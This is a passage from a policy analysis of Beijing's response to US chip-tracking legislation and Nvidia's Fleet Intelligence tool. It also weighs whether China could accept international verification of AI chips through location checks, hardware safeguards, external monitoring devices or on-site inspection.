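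But Beijing's later decisions seem inconsistent with a belief that Nvidia's chips were inherently dangerous. It has let several large internet companies import about 10,000 H200s each, and it has not published any test that the H200 passed and the H20 failed. Officials may think the risk is tolerable in a private company's data centre, or the backdoor may never have been their main concern.

Dependence on American supply is a more convincing security concern. Washington has stopped and restarted H20 sales at will, so buyers have reason to worry about relying on the chip even if it has no shutdown switch.

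Another possibility is that the summons was a bargaining move. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that it came only days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. The antitrust finding also coincided with talks, which makes the timing look less accidental. Beijing's aim is less clear. It may have wanted to make the Chip Security Act more expensive for Nvidia by showing that the company would lose its Chinese customers over tracking, though the warning did not stop the bill. Beijing was not seeking access to the H20, which it already had and did not much want.

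A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains how China treated Nvidia after the summons. Officials have kept limiting Nvidia's sales long after the CAC stopped talking publicly about backdoors, and the limits depend on what Chinese chips can do. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials would allow limited H200 purchases for training AI models, where Chinese alternatives are weaker, but wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running finished models. That distinction fits an industrial policy and has no obvious security rationale.

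It does not explain why the CAC raised tracking in particular, or why in July 2025. Most likely, the American proposals genuinely worried officials and also gave them a convenient occasion to act when they already wanted companies to buy fewer American chips. No public document shows how much each motive mattered.

### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026 that would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods of checking for smuggling. These methods include inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies and a "ping" that makes a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would therefore not necessarily require electronic tracking, and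 none of these options would disable a chip.

The revised bill is also slower and weaker than the original. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two texts:

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
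| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires those it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

The last two rows probably matter most to Beijing, because they leave open what a stronger mechanism might do. Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and someone would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Depending on how Congress wrote it, this requirement could amount to the remote shutdown power the CAC warned about.

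In July 2026, senators moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators do not appear to have released a final text yet, so it is uncertain whether it will include the Chip Security Act.

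The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster is promoting the bill, so his word alone is not conclusive, but the existence of Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

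### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory for some customers

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that buy large numbers of AI chips and rent out the computing power. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia said it would use the tool to verify the identity and location of chips, and would keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there.

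Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time because the Commerce Department had just issued its remote-access rule and US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had smuggled chips to China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to "detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

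Nvidia did not say when the order takes effect, exactly which customers it covers, or whether they must install the software on chips they already own. A Chinese technology article, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), pointed out these gaps and cautioned against thinking of the tool as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system, a distinction the CAC had not made in 2025.

Chinese officials do not seem to have replied publicly to the order or to Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances. They did respond to the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "negative content about China" in the legislation and warned of damage to supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Neither tracking nor backdoors came up in the quoted remarks.

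The Foreign Ministry responded even more mildly to another Nvidia policy. On 3 November, a reporter asked about a Financial Times story that Nvidia was requiring some data-centre partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Spokesperson Mao Ning said she did not know the details and that cooperation should be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, according to 每经网's *外交部回应"英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业"有关报道* (2026).

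## Could China accept checks on its AI chips under an international agreement?

The CAC objected to the idea of an American company checking chips in China for the American government. An international agreement on AI would need more intrusive checks, but China would have a say in their design, and they would also apply to American data centres. Chinese officials have said little in public about such an arrangement, so the best evidence is how well the proposed checks address China's objections and how Beijing has treated inspection in other fields.

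### What the checks would have to establish

If the United States and China agreed to ban training AI models above a certain size, each would want evidence that the other was complying. A verification regime is the agreed set of checks that provides this evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends starting with the chips, because AI developers need them and only a few companies make them. Inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of chips are, and then whether anyone is using them for a banned training run.

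A regime would also have to track new chips from the factory and search for old ones that a government had not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals and finds that they focus mainly on monitoring chips at declared sites and less on these two tasks.

Export enforcement checks only whether a chip has gone somewhere its licence does not allow. One state writes the rule, collects the data and punishes offenders, without opening its own data centres to foreign inspectors. A treaty would cover both Chinese-made and imported chips, and what Chinese companies do with them. It would therefore reveal far more about China than the Chip Security Act would, but it would also give China the same information about the United States.

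The CAC's 2025 complaint about Nvidia suggests that Beijing would want to know who controls any proposed mechanism, what data leaves the country, and whether a foreigner can switch the chips off. This is an inference, since the CAC was not discussing a treaty.

### Four designs

Nvidia, a US firm, already runs location checks through its Fleet Intelligence service. They show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart think the chips' secret keys need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the checks. To accept them, China would have to trust Nvidia with its chips' locations and trust the US government not to demand more. An international body could run the servers and receive the data instead, but Nvidia would still write the software on the chip.

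Researchers have proposed jointly designed hardware safeguards that would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the chip's owner had declared. In principle, it could then report only whether the two matched, so no model or data would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

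Each government would have to be sure the other had not hidden a flaw in the processor, so both would want to examine the design and take apart finished units. The bigger problem for China is that the processor could also control which other chips an AI chip may connect to. That is close to the remote shutdown the CAC warned about, and four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include an outright kill switch. China could insist on a processor that only records, or one that acts only when both governments approve. Either limit would make the processor less effective against a government that had decided to cheat.

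Devices outside the chips, such as meters on a data centre's power supply and network cables, can give clues about what the chips are doing, whoever made the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a state that was trying to disguise a training run. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside.

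This works because training and ordinary use produce very different amounts of traffic. When many chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 2 bytes each takes about 200 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a user takes about 6 kilobytes. A link that is fast enough for answers can therefore be far too slow for training, although developers are finding ways to train with less traffic.

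Scher and Thiergart think this limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would have to install and monitor the equipment, but they would not put foreign software on the chip.

**On-site inspection.** Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start immediately, and seven of the eight proposals include inspectors. Counting chips does not show what they are doing. To check that, inspectors might rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, but no such data centre exists yet. China would have to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings, but they would have no electronic access after leaving unless China agreed to it.

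| Design | Who controls it | What leaves China | Could a foreigner disable chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks by a US firm | The firm, under US law | Identity and rough location of each chip | Not through the check itself |
| Joint hardware safeguards | Both governments, if both can inspect the design | Possibly just a pass or fail | Yes, in some versions |
| Devices outside the chip | Both governments or a joint body | Summaries of power use and traffic | No, if they only measure or set a fixed limit |
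| On-site inspection | Inspectors, under agreed rules | Chip counts and whatever inspectors see | No |

Inspection combined with outside devices fits the CAC's complaint best because it avoids foreign software and remote shutdown. It is also closer to being ready than the joint hardware. However, China would give up some secrecy, because inspectors could notice things in a building that a location signal would not reveal. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar tradeoff in general terms, in which physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

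### How much would checks on Nvidia chips miss?

Checks built into Nvidia products would not cover Chinese-made chips. Nobody seems to publish a reliable figure for what share of China's AI computing power they supply, but a few numbers give a rough range.

The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them, or about 5.5%, to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That would be 18% of Epoch's figure for China. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so they would make up a smaller share of China's computing power than of its chips. But Huawei also made chips in other years, other Chinese companies make them too, and some industry analysts estimate that Huawei's output is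 far higher than Kessler said.

The Institute for Progress forecast mentioned earlier implied that rented and smuggled chips would together supply about 40% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If nearly all of those chips are American designs, the forecast suggests that domestic chips would supply at most about 60%, minus any share from legal imports.

The domestic share is therefore probably somewhere between a fifth and a half. This estimate is loose because Epoch's count may leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the forecast predates the remote-access rule. The share is likely to grow while Beijing restricts Nvidia's better chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent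 says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

The gap matters more than its size suggests, because a government that wanted to break an agreement would use the unchecked chips. To close it, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories such as SMIC's, or at least to their production records. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a strict regime would stop production at any factory it could not track, which would be a major concession for a country that has spent a decade building up its own chipmakers.

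Finding undeclared chips would be harder still. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. All the chips that Epoch attributes to China would fit into about 110 sites of that size. Epoch located the facilities holding only 15% of the world's chips, though it searched only for large sites and used public sources.

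### Why China might refuse

The simplest reason China might refuse is sovereignty. Beijing has spent four years condemning "long-arm jurisdiction", so letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be awkward, even under a treaty it had signed. Some of those data centres may do military or intelligence work, and the United States would have the same worry about inspections of its own.

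An honest declaration of China's chips would also reveal which companies held smuggled ones and who had supplied them. Washington could then put those companies and their suppliers on the Entity List. China would probably want an amnesty for existing stocks before it declared anything, and the US Congress might not like that.

Distrust after the chip controls makes an agreement harder. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw November's new chip curbs as a test of the détente. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make monitoring easier by leaving fewer governments with large stocks of chips, and two of the eight proposals would keep controls on chipmaking equipment in place under the agreement. To Beijing, such an agreement could look like a way to make the American controls permanent.

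China's stance on nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted US attempts to bring it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the US and Russia. It could make the same argument about chips, because it has about 5% of the world's stock and so has little reason to accept a freeze that preserves the gap.

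### Why it might agree

China has accepted foreign inspectors before, under rules that applied to every member of a treaty. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and the treaty's inspectors have visited sites in China hundreds of times. The convention also offers a model for protecting secrets. When one member demands a short-notice inspection of another, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

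China's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections shows that Beijing doesn't reject foreign inspection on principle. But China lost little by giving up chemical weapons, because by then they had limited military value. Advanced AI matters far more to its economy and its army, and inspectors would be looking at its leading companies.

Beijing has also asked for international rules on AI. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals favour shared standards and more help for poorer countries, but they do not offer anyone access to Chinese data centres. The 2023 initiative also opposed "unilateral coercive measures"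 in the AI supply chain, a clear reference to the chip controls.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and several Western researchers signed a 2024 statement from Venice calling for work on methods that would let states verify the safety claims of AI developers and perhaps of other states. The Chinese signatories were not speaking for their government, but if it ever wanted to negotiate, it would have experts at home who had thought about verification.

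A deal could also offer China technology it wants. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that would by default deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it, which implies that members would have a better claim to them. Chips alone may no longer tempt Beijing much, given how it has treated the H200. ASML's best lithography machines would appeal to it more, but Washington would probably be least willing to concede those.

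### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more positive and describes the visit as a step towards a more pragmatic approach.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results of Xi's September state visit to Washington in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh is an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The two sides also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet announced the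 same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. According to the fact sheet, both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be useful in an emergency, but each government would decide what to report, and the other could not verify those reports.

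The record of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase does not appear in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account describes no such agreement, only Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

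The reported promise about military AI also comes from the American side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Xinhua's account does not mention the promise. China had already accepted a narrower version of the idea in 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the broader pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

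China's September list, its November account and the AI commitments that the White House announced in September don't mention verification, inspections, chip tracking or limits on computing power. At the September talks, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He was probably referring to the chip controls, but China could easily use the same argument against inspectors.

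The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI more openly than Beijing has. After the September deal, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump agreed that AI's risks needed careful management but said that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Washington might therefore reject a proposal for international inspectors before Beijing had to respond to it.
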